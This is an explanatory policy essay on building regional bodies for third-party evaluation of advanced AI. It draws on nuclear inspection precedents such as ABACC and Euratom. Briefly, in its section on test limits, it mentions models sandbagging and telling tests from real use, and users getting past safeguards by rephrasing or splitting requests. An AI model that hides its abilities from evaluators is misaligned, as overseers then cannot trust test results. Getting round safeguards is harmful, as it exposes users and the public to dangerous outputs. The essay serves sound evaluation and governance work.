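# Designing regional institutions for third-party evaluation of advanced AI

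## What AI evaluators test and what nuclear inspectors check

Third-party evaluation of AI is the testing of an AI model, or of the protections around it, by a body that is neither the model's developer nor its customer. Only a few governments run bodies that do this work. A group of neighbouring states could set up a shared body, or regional evaluator, though some of them might well be rivals. Nuclear inspection offers two working precedents for such an arrangement. Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants for more than three decades, and inspectors from the European Commission check nuclear material across the European Union. AI evaluators and nuclear inspectors use some of the same terms but try to answer rather different questions, so borrowing from these precedents requires some knowledge of both fields.

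### Models, systems and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. The developer, a company or laboratory, trains the model rather than writing its rules by hand. Training runs enormous numbers of examples through the program and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the outputs improve. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, alter and test the model at their own pace. Some developers let anyone download the weights, and their models are called "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to the model and receive answers.

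People rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the system around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. It might browse the web, write files or hand tasks to other agents. Developers call the software that supplies an agent's tools and memory "scaffolding". The same model can make a good or a poor agent depending on its scaffolding, which causes evaluators a lot of trouble.

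### What an evaluator can test

An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model or system, before or after release. The word covers several tasks that people often confuse with one another.

Capability tests examine what a model can do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or guide a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen. Evaluators usually want the model's protections switched off for these tests, because they can't tell from a refusal what the model could have answered.

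AI evaluators also test safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or adding a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A "red team" attacks the safeguard and records how much effort it takes to breach it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, such attacks have become more difficult, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

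Evaluators can also test the deployed system, which is the product people use, including its filters, tools and updates. Its results can differ from those of the model alone without either test being wrong. For example, a model may have dangerous knowledge that ordinary users cannot extract from the product. The capability result is the more worrying one for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards more easily.

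### What goes into a test and what comes out

The evaluator first needs tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often questions with known answers. To test hacking skills, evaluators borrow "capture-the-flag" exercises from security training, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of information. In an uplift study, two groups of human volunteers attempt the same task, one with the model and the other with only something like an internet connection. The difference between the groups' results is the model's contribution.

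Model access is what the developer lets the evaluator do with the model. With the shallowest access, the evaluator types into the public product like any customer. An API allows thousands of automated trials. Deeper access might include a version without filters or, at the deepest level, the weights. An evaluator with shallow access may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability or a filter is hiding it.

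Computing power also matters, more than it used to, because many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they can spend more computation on those steps. The amount of computation allowed is therefore one of the test's settings. Finally, someone has to score the results. This is easy when the question is whether a program broke into its target, but much harder when experts must judge whether a laboratory plan would have worked.

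An AI evaluation measures how many of a set of tasks a specific version of a model completed with given tools and a given budget. To decide from this score whether the model is safe, a government also has to judge how much risk it will accept.

### Why a test shows the least a model can do

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a set of real software. Another AI system, or even the same model on another attempt or with a different set-up, might find some of the 23% that this agent missed.

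Let S(c) be a model's score under conditions c, which include the instructions, tools, computing budget and number of attempts. An evaluator tries a handful of conditions and reports the best score. The most the model can do is the maximum of S(c) over all the conditions anyone might ever try, which is at least as high as the evaluator's best score and may be far higher.

A model can be more capable than its evaluation showed. Its abilities may grow after the test if someone gives it more computing power, writes better scaffolding, or trains it further on a narrow task. It may also perform below its real ability during the test, which is called "sandbagging", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use. Developers have already had to act on this kind of uncertainty. In 2025, several of them released models with additional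 safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

However, tests often overstate a model's abilities. The same report describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do impressively on tests but worse in messy real conditions. Sometimes the model has already seen the test questions during training. These problems limit what "at least" can mean. A success proves that the model can do the tested task, provided that the answers had not leaked. It does not show that the task resembles the real danger, so a good evaluator spends much of their effort checking that.

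The asymmetry is reversed when evaluators test an AI model's safeguards. One successful attack proves that the safeguards have a vulnerability, while a week without one shows only that this team did not find any in the time it had.

### What nuclear inspectors check

Nuclear inspectors check where all the nuclear material is and whether the government in charge of it is telling the truth. They do not need to discover what plutonium can do, because physicists have known that since the 1940s. Nuclear safeguards are checks on a state: the accounting, monitoring and inspection meant to show that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In AI, the word "safeguard" instead means a feature of a product.

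The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, is the global nuclear inspectorate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members, apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025. In 2024, its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

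ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, covers only Argentina and Brazil, which created it in 1991 to run a common accounting system and verify that neither country diverts material to weapons. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was created by a 1957 treaty and has the same members as the European Union. The European Commission carries out its inspections. The IAEA also works in both regions, alongside the regional body.

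Nuclear inspection starts with a declaration, in which the state describes its nuclear activities and reports what nuclear material it holds, where it is, and what has come in and gone out. Many states have also accepted an "additional protocol", under which they declare related research, buildings on nuclear sites and exports of certain equipment. A state with nothing to report under a heading is expected to write "nothing to declare", so that a blank does not count as an answer.

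A declaration is correct if what it lists is true. Inspectors compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count items and take measurements of their own. They rarely measure everything. A plan might call for counting all the fresh fuel and then measuring enough of it to have a 50% chance of catching a gross defect. In plants that handle powders and liquids they also draw up a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

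The result should be zero but hardly ever is, because every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore ask whether measurement error could plausibly explain a difference that large, and whether the figure keeps drifting in the same direction from one period to the next. The *IAEA Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists ways a state might cheat, including overstating shipments, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection.

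A declaration is complete if it leaves nothing out, and this is harder to check. Until the 1990s, inspectors concentrated on the material that states had declared. Then Iraq was found to have built an undeclared nuclear programme alongside its declared one. The IAEA responded with reforms that led to the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. Inspectors now wipe surfaces with clean cloths to look for telltale particles, study satellite images and trade records, and can ask to see more places. Even so, the IAEA offers only "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is impossible. AI evaluators face much the same difficulty when they try to establish the most a model can do, because finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something.

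*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for RAND, an American research institute, applies the same division to AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Verification involves checking that the declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, for instance in a hidden data centre. An evaluator that tests only the models developers hand over is checking only what has been declared.

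### Between visits, and how much is too much

Nuclear inspectors leave seals and cameras in place between visits. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container but does not keep anyone out. Some seals are electronic and log every opening and closing, while simpler ones use a wire loop and a body with unique markings. If the seal is intact, inspectors have less need to measure the contents again. A worker may break a seal by accident or in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft, and inspectors measure the material to check whether any is missing.

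Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should alarm them. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive device. It allows for losses in manufacturing, so it differs from the critical mass, the minimum that will sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA pairs it with an estimate of how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, pessimistically assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else.

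| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in irradiated reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The quantity gives inspectors something definite to look for, and the time tells them how soon they have to notice.

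### Reaching an independent conclusion

Two inspectorates working in the same plant could save money by sharing everything, but one might then just repeat the other's conclusions. An independent conclusion is one that a verifier reaches from evidence it can check itself, even when a partner did part of the work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists independent conclusions as a principle of the South American arrangement, in which ABACC and the IAEA coordinate their activities but each draws its own conclusions.

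The IAEA can share instruments and remain independent if written procedures protect its ability to judge for itself. If someone has compromised a security-critical part of an instrument, the IAEA can no longer use its readings for independent measurements. In AI testing, an institute needs to do more than read a developer's safety report and find it persuasive. It can begin to reach an independent conclusion by rerunning a sample of the tests on a model that it can confirm is the right one.

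### States that use AI but cannot test it

A country with no nuclear inspectors of its own can still read the IAEA's annual conclusions about its neighbours, but there is no global verifier for AI. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions that have followed Britain and the United States in setting up an AI safety institute or a similar body that tests models. It counts the whole European Union as one jurisdiction.

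Most other countries nevertheless use advanced AI in their government offices, hospitals and banks. Their governments learn about its dangers from the developer, which has commercial reasons to keep some information private, or from a foreign institute with its own government's priorities. Neither may have tested much in the local languages, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance tends to decline outside English. Any state can download an open-weight model, but someone still has to write the test tasks, pay for the hardware and interpret the results. If one state in a tense region did this alone, neighbouring rivals would have little reason to believe its scores.

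## Deciding whether a region needs its own evaluator

A shared evaluator takes years to build and needs the consent of governments that may not trust each other. Before starting one, a government without a testing laboratory should consider the alternatives. It could rely on developers' own reports, read the results foreign institutes publish, hire a private evaluator, build a national institute, join the international network of such institutes, or combine several of these.

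### Relying on other people's tests

Developers often publish test results when they release a model, so their reports are the fastest source a government has, though also the least independent. A foreign institute has less reason to present the model favorably, but it has no duty to answer another government's questions.

Some dangers hardly vary by region. If a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, it can do so for a user in Lagos as well as one in London, so a small state would learn little by paying to repeat the test. Safeguards are different, because a filter that catches a request in English may miss the same request in Khmer.

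*Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, examines what tests borrowed from elsewhere leave out. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The brief covers "AI assurance", which includes both third-party evaluation and checks that developers run on themselves. Dias argues that rich countries have developed most of this work, mainly in English, and that it focuses on the harms they know best. Fewer than 20% of the world's people speak English, and Southeast Asia alone has about 1,200 languages. Risks also vary by region. Fraud by criminal groups is among the most common AI risks in Southeast Asia, while Pacific island states worry more about environmental damage and the use of indigenous data.

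Translating an existing test is not always enough. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, checks whether a model's answers rely on stereotypes about age, gender, race, religion and other traits. It has no questions about caste, so evaluators in India had to rework it before they could test a model. They changed some question templates by hand, added others, and had people check that the results made sense in India. Then they machine-translated the templates into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the translations, and devised new ways of scoring. A foreign institute has little reason to do this much work for another country.

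### What it costs to test

Running an existing test can be fairly cheap. Dias gives the example of HELM, a large benchmark from Stanford University that covers 30 models and took 17.4 million queries. Access to the closed models cost $38,001, and the open ones needed 19,500 hours on GPUs, the chips that run AI models. That is about 27 GPUs running for a month. Most governments could afford this, although testing agents that work for hours on a single task would cost far more.

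Many of Dias's interviewees named computing power as a major obstacle. Only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI, and renting a GPU set-up from Google's cloud costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month. A finance ministry should be able to afford even the upper figure, though a university may not. Skilled people are harder to get than computing power, because evaluation needs programmers, statisticians and subject experts, and many of those trained in poorer countries leave for better pay abroad.

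A government can hire a private evaluator instead of employing these people itself. This suits a single decision with a deadline, and the contract can specify the languages and risks to test. However, the firm may also work for the developer, or hope to. The market is also small. One of Dias's interviewees said that the companies carrying out assurance in developing countries are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it to comply with rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

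A national institute gives a government its own staff and its own choice of tests, at a permanent cost. Dias reports these 2025 allocations for AI safety institutes, beside the initial sums that India and Brazil set aside for trust and safety in AI:

| Government | Allocation (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States | 82 million |
| United Kingdom | 65 million |
| European Union | 51 million |
| Canada | 36.5 million |
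| Brazil | 7 million |
| India | 2 million |

The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. India and Brazil, two of the largest developing economies, together have less than a seventh of the British sum.

### Joining the Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" and describes a narrower, more technical purpose of improving how members measure what AI models do. Members also run joint tests.

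Membership in the Network could help a new institute avoid repeating old mistakes, and it lets small members be heard when larger ones choose methods. But members still need people who can run evaluations, or they can't do much with better methods. In practice, the Network also isn't open to everyone. Dias counts Kenya as its only developing-country member, although India and China also have a safety institute or agency. Limited participation is common in AI diplomacy. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body found that seven countries took part in all seven of the major non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none.

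Roughly, the choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Cost | Independence | Speed | Fit with local languages and risks | Bargaining power with developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports | Almost none | None | Immediate | Poor | None |
| Foreign institutes' results | Almost none | From the developer, not from the foreign government | Up to the institute | Usually poor | None |
| Private evaluator | A fee for each job | Depends on its other clients | Weeks or months | Good, if the contract requires it | Little |
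| National institute | High and permanent | Good at home, doubtful to rivals | Slow to build, then fast | Good | Depends on the size of the market |
| The Network | Staff who can take part | Members still reach their own conclusions | Slow to join | Fair | Some, through larger members |
| Regional evaluator | Shared, plus the cost of cooperating | Potentially good, even to rivals | Slowest to build | Good, if members pay for it | Potentially strong, if members act together |

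### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Southeast Asia is trying to build a regional body for AI safety. On 26 October 2025 the leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) met in Kuala Lumpur and adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI Safe. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the international Network. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network*, an entry in a database of digital laws, lists ten states as supporting the declaration. Timor-Leste became ASEAN's eleventh member on the day of the declaration.

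The arrangement is voluntary and non-binding, and the two accounts cited here do not list model testing among its tasks. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary written for civil society groups, ASEAN AI Safe is to share knowledge, coordinate research and help members develop safeguards. The leaders left its operating rules and funding to their digital ministers, and asked Malaysia to draft a proposal. In *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025), MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian agency whose technology centre ran the feasibility study, similarly expects the body to support two existing groups of officials, build members' skills and promote safety research.

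Progress has been slow. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, nine months before the declaration. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) anticipated a headquarters in Malaysia early in 2026, with a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials. After the ministers met again in Hanoi in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026) from that meeting affirms a commitment to "operationalise the Network" but gives no budget or opening date.

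In July 2026, eighteen months after the ministers first endorsed the project, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, was still promising that it "will be formally established within this year" (Kao 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*). The digital ministers next meet in Brunei in January 2027.

ASEAN has given AI testing to its Working Group on AI Governance, a group of officials, rather than to ASEAN AI Safe. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) assigns the working group cooperation on AI testing, safety benchmarks and evaluation methods, partly through an ASEAN Programme on AI Governance and Safety Testing. It describes ASEAN AI Safe's partnership programme as capacity building. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* also puts the working group in the lead and lists ASEAN AI Safe as a supporting mechanism. If Southeast Asia does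 get a regional evaluator, it may well grow out of the working group.

The working group would then have to show that it is independent of the developers. Its 2025 activities included a Microsoft seminar on the "new AI economy" and a course for policy leaders held with Google, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a web page from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA. It makes sense for officials to learn from the companies that know most about AI, but these ties would look worse if the group also evaluated those companies' models.

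Outside governments are also offering help. At the January meeting, ASEAN's ministers welcomed or endorsed digital work plans that touch on AI with Japan, South Korea, the United States, Russia and the European Union. On 17 November 2026, Japan announced a further partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security (EconoTimes, *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit*, 2026). A day earlier, Malaysia had asked to work more closely with China on AI rules (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). A region is in a better position with several competing offers than with one. But an evaluator that took most of its money or methods from one outside power would struggle to convince members closer to another.

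ASEAN already has some testing experience through Singapore, which also belongs to the international Network. In February 2025, Singapore's digital ministry announced a joint testing report with Japan and a pilot scheme for testing AI applications (MDDI, *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, 2025). Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has also published a catalogue of tests for language models. Paying Singapore to do the work might be the quickest way to start a regional evaluator. The other members would then be relying on a foreign institute again, although it would be nearer and they might have more say over it.

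### Other regions

The brief by Dias describes smaller efforts elsewhere, none of them an evaluator shared by governments. In Latin America, Somos Civic Lab is developing a form of red teaming that involves policymakers and affected communities. Data protection laws in Kenya and neighbouring countries restrict the movement of personal data, including data that evaluators need for tests. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, has therefore had to use techniques that leave the data on local devices, which Dias describes as costly and extremely difficult to set up. Any regional evaluator would face the same problem, and would need either an exemption agreed by its members or a way to run tests where the data is held.

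Governments in different regions also want different things from an evaluator. Those in Africa and the Middle East are concentrating on building infrastructure and using AI, so Dias suggests that they may care most about whether a system works well enough to justify its price. In Latin America and the Caribbean, efforts to govern AI centre on human rights. An evaluator modelled on the British institute, which emphasises severe security threats, might focus on questions that few of these governments have raised.

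### The case against a regional body

Sceptics can point to ASEAN, which already had a working group on AI and has since added a safety network to support it and a testing programme. A regional evaluator could add more meetings, taking up the time of the few people in the region who can test models. It might also repeat work that larger institutes have done better. And if no member has much expertise or money, pooling may only produce a weak institute that has to satisfy eleven governments.

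The financial argument for sharing is simple enough to write down. Suppose that n states each need an evaluator, that the part they all need (general tests, hardware, core staff) costs F a year, and that working together adds a cost C for such things as meetings, translation and extra security between rivals. Each state's local tests cost the same either way. Then:

saving from sharing = (n − 1) × F − C

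With five states and an F of $10 million, sharing saves money as long as C stays below $40 million. That holds only if all five would otherwise have built their own institutes. If none would have, the regional body is a new expense of F + C, and its results have to be worth that much.

If each of ASEAN's eleven members paid as much as India's initial allocation, an optimistic assumption for Timor-Leste, they would have a pooled budget of $22 million. That is about a third of the British institute's allocation and 60% of the Canadian one. It would be too little to build a rival to the British institute, but it could pay for a good deal of testing in Thai, Vietnamese and Tagalog. The objection about duplication is also much weaker if the regional body accepts foreign results on dangerous capabilities, reruns only a sample, and spends the rest of its budget on local safeguards and scams.

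ASEAN has shared a technical service before. Since May 2025, every member has been on the information-sharing platform of its regional computer emergency response team, which passes on warnings about cyberattacks. This precedent is encouraging, but an evaluator may be harder to share. Governments lose little by telling each other about a common attacker, whereas an evaluator might publish something unwelcome about a member's own AI model or a system its police use.

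Bargaining power is the hardest benefit to judge. *Stronger AI safeguards needed* (The Star, 2026) reports that Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, argued in November 2026 that technology corporations must not dictate how AI develops or who governs it. Most states can do little about this alone. India accounts for 16% of visits to ChatGPT and Brazil for 5.8%, so OpenAI has reason to listen to them, but it could lose most smaller markets with little effect on its business. Governments also fear retaliation. Dias notes that the EU's AI Act provoked threats of tariffs, and that most developing economies lack the leverage to withstand such pressure, especially if they depend on aid. A group of states would be harder for companies to ignore and for other governments to punish.

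This only works if the member states act together. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026), an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, argues that binding rules would give ASEAN's members collective leverage that voluntary guides cannot. That seems right as far as developers are concerned, because under a voluntary scheme a company that refuses to let the evaluator test its model can keep selling in every member state. The members could change that without a full AI law, for instance by agreeing that their ministries will buy only models the evaluator has tested. The EU can go further because it has enforcement powers.

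### When each choice makes sense

A small state can reasonably rely on developers and foreign institutes if its people mostly use AI in English or another well-tested language and its government does not yet use AI for anything critical. Almost any state can also reasonably rely on them to learn about dangerous capabilities, if more than one institute has tested the model.

A private evaluator is the better choice when a ministry has to make a specific decision by a deadline, such as whether to put a chatbot in its hospitals. Neighbouring countries with the same question can share a contract, which gives them some of the benefits of a regional body without a treaty. They should ask how much of the evaluator's income comes from AI developers.

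A national institute makes sense for a country with a large market, enough specialists to staff it, and a government willing to fund it for many years. India and Brazil meet at least the first condition. Joining the Network is worthwhile once a government has even a few capable testers, and members can still join a regional body.

A regional evaluator depends on three conditions. Its members should share languages or risks that outsiders neglect, at least one member should already have people who can test models, and the members must be willing to act on the results together. The case is strongest where neighbours distrust each other, because each needs findings that the others will believe, and neither a national institute nor a firm hired by one side can supply them. Without such distrust, a shared evaluation contract may meet the need for less money. ASEAN has the neglected languages and,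 in Singapore, some of the expertise, but its members have not yet agreed to be bound by an evaluator's findings.

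## How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In 1991 Argentina and Brazil each opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors from the other, a step ASEAN's members have not taken. A few years earlier, both had been enriching uranium in secret. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can, with some rearrangement, make material for a bomb.

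### From rivalry to a common system

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America for generations without becoming mortal enemies. In the 1970s their military governments sped up their nuclear programmes, and people in the United States worried that one or both would build a bomb, according to *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022). Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered unfair because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else.

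Argentine and Brazilian engineers got on better than their governments did. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, describes how Jorge Cosentino, the director of Argentina's Atucha nuclear power plant, hosted a Brazilian engineer there in 1973 and a delegation from Brazil's war college in 1974. Cosentino argued that the two countries could learn from each other's different types of reactor, and that working together would calm foreign suspicions. Brazil's foreign minister passed the idea on to President Geisel, who wrote on the memo that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled other matters. The main one was the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay planned to build on the Paraná river. Argentina feared it would spoil its own dam project downstream.

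Two proposals also came from abroad. In 1974 West Germany, which hoped to sell Brazil eight reactors, proposed a South American version of Euratom called SUDATOM. In 1977 Paul Findley, a US congressman, suggested that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and inspect each other's plants. Argentina's foreign ministry liked Findley's plan, partly because it might ease a quarrel with Canada, a major supplier. Brazil rejected both proposals, but in 1991 it accepted an arrangement close to Findley's.

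A treaty settled the river dispute in 1979. The following year, military presidents Jorge Videla of Argentina and João Figueiredo of Brazil signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, and technical experts began to meet informally. Neither president promised to give up the option of building a bomb. In 1982, Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and military planners in both countries began to worry less about each other and more about distant powers. Civilian government returned to Argentina in 1983 and to Brazil in 1985.

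In May 1985 the new Argentine government proposed a system of bilateral control. That November, presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney signed a declaration committing both countries to purely peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and set up a joint group to work out the details. Resistance from Brazil's armed forces kept Sarney from going much further. But the presidents did tour the enrichment plants their countries had built in secret, at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina in 1987 and at Iperó in Brazil in 1988.

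Meanwhile, a technical working group met every month, alternately in Argentina and Brazil, to design what became the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, a set of rules for recording and checking nuclear material in both countries. Without common rules, an Argentine visitor could not easily tell whether a mismatch in a Brazilian plant's records meant missing uranium or just a different way of counting. Drafting the final text took about a year, and some of the people who worked on it already knew each other from a training course.

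The negotiators expected the two national nuclear commissions to inspect each other directly. In late 1990, however, presidents Carlos Menem of Argentina and Fernando Collor of Brazil surprised them by announcing that they wanted a new organisation to run the system. Marco Marzo, a negotiator who later became secretary of that organisation, ABACC, recalled that the aim was to avoid an immediate dispute between the two governments if Argentine officials found something odd in a Brazilian plant. A joint agency could look into the problem first. One Brazilian safeguards expert compared such an agency to cotton wool between two crystals. It would also stand between the two countries and the IAEA, since Brazil suspected that IAEA inspectors might steal industrial secrets.

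Menem and Collor signed the agreement creating ABACC in Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991. The agreement bans all nuclear explosives, including "peaceful" ones for jobs such as digging canals, on the grounds that nobody can tell them apart from bombs. It took effect on 12 December 1991, and a day later the two countries and ABACC signed a four-party agreement with the IAEA. In 1994 both countries brought into force the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

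### What each side wanted

Besides its enrichment plant, Brazil had secretly prepared a site in the Amazon for a nuclear test. Collor symbolically closed the site in 1990 by throwing in a spadeful of lime. Neither country is known to have built a weapon, but each had technology that it did not want the other, or the IAEA, to copy.

Both countries also stood to gain. Alfonsín wanted to convince the world that Argentina's programme was peaceful without joining a treaty that Argentines resented. A Brazilian ambassador noted in 1985 that regional control would make the Argentine programme look more legitimate. Brazil had a similar problem. The United States was blocking sales of fast computers that Brazil's state oil company and space institute needed, partly because it suspected Brazil of running a secret weapons programme.

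ABACC's staff tend to credit the engineers with the breakthrough. Sonia Fernández Moreno, one of its directors of planning and evaluation, told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and technicians and then spread to politicians. The archives partly support this account. Engineers were on friendly terms long before their governments were, and they had worked out much of the common system before the presidents decided who should run it. But the visits of 1973 and 1974 led to little while the river dispute continued, and the joint group existed because two presidents had asked for it. The engineers' work gave the politicians a practical arrangement to sign once they were ready.

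### Who runs ABACC

A four-member commission governs ABACC. Each country appoints two members, and in 2022 each pair was one official from the foreign ministry and one from the nuclear authority. The commission sets guidelines and supervises the secretariat, which does the daily work from Rio de Janeiro.

The secretariat has six Argentine and six Brazilian members, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Its two most senior officials, the secretary and deputy secretary, come from different countries and swap jobs every year. Other pairs handle operations, accounting, technical support, and planning and evaluation, so an official from each country sees most of the important work. This costs more than having one person do each job, but neither government has to rely on the other's word about what the agency is doing.

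The inspectors are experts on loan from their regular jobs. Their governments nominate them, the commission appoints them, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions. Argentines inspect Brazilian sites, and vice versa. Luers calls this the "neighbour-watching neighbour" principle in *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*. During a mission, the inspectors answer to ABACC's secretary and may not take orders from their own government.

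### An inspection from declaration to report

Argentina and Brazil start by sending ABACC accounting reports on their nuclear material (579 in 2024). They also describe how each plant is built, and inspectors make "design visits" to check that the description is still accurate, since an extra pipe or door might let someone remove material unnoticed. ABACC's planning officers plan the year's inspections and write a procedure for each site. Its operations officers then choose inspectors from the country not being inspected and coordinate the visit with the IAEA, which often inspects at the same time.

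At the plant, the team checks the books, the stock, the seals and the camera recordings. In 2024 ABACC's teams made 1,581 measurements with portable instruments and took 49 samples of nuclear material. They also took 56 environmental samples to look for stray uranium particles. ABACC has no laboratory of its own, so samples from Brazil may go to a laboratory in Argentina, and vice versa.

Staff at headquarters analyse the data and pass the results to the national authorities and the IAEA. The secretariat also issues an overall conclusion for the year. If one country seriously breaches the 1991 agreement, the other may suspend or end it, and must notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

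Operators do not always know when to expect a visit. Of the 112 inspections in 2024, 48 checked a site's whole stock, 47 were interim or short-notice inspections and 17 were unannounced. The table combines Dunlap's figures for 2020 with those from the 2024 report, ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) and, for 2025, ABACC's website.

| Year | Inspections | Design visits | Inspector-days | Facilities |
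|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 114 | 70 | 889 | 77 |
| 2023 | 108 | 59 | 340 | about 75 |
| 2024 | 112 | 61 | 543 | 75 |
| 2025 | 119 | not given | not given | 75 |

An inspector-day is one inspector at work at a facility for one day. The number of inspections hardly changes from year to year, but the number of inspector-days does. It rose by 60% between 2023 and 2024, mainly because Brazil's Angra 2 power plant was moving used fuel into dry storage and inspectors had to be there almost continuously from April to September. The 889 days reported for 2020 may not be comparable. The 2024 report separates the 543 days of inspection from about 1,200 days on which inspectors were available, and the 2020 figure could be either.

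Argentina and Brazil are equal partners, but Brazil is inspected more. Argentina has 50 of the 75 facilities, but many are small laboratories and stores. Brazil accounted for 71% of the inspector-days in 2024 and 15 of the 17 unannounced inspections. Even in 2023, without the work at Angra 2, Brazil required slightly more inspector-days than Argentina, despite having half as many sites.

### The screened centrifuges at Resende

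In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, about 160 kilometres from Rio de Janeiro. The plant uses centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at great speed to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Brazil had put panels around the centrifuges and refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. It said it was protecting its technology from industrial spies, but the IAEA had to be sure that the panels were not also hiding a safeguards violation.

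Inspectors can learn a good deal about such a plant without seeing the centrifuges, because everything that goes in must come out:

feed = product + waste

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste

Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and leaves waste that is 0.3% uranium-235. It would produce about 111 kg of reactor fuel at 4%, but less than 5 kg of bomb material at 90%. Inspectors who weigh and sample the cylinders of uranium can easily tell the difference.

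These sums miss any uranium that bypasses the inspectors. An operator could connect an undeclared cylinder to a hidden pipe, enrich its contents and remove them, and the declared material would still balance. The IAEA therefore cared a great deal about the pipes and valves. Its experts visited Resende in October 2004, and Brazil and the IAEA reached a compromise the following month. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the piping and connections around them. The plant opened in 2006.

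The compromise worked because both sides could specify exactly what the IAEA needed to see and what Brazil needed to hide, and these overlapped less than they had first seemed to. Mutual inspection through ABACC had covered Brazil's nuclear material for over a decade, but it had not prevented the dispute because the IAEA still insisted on enough access to judge for itself.

### Fuel for a submarine

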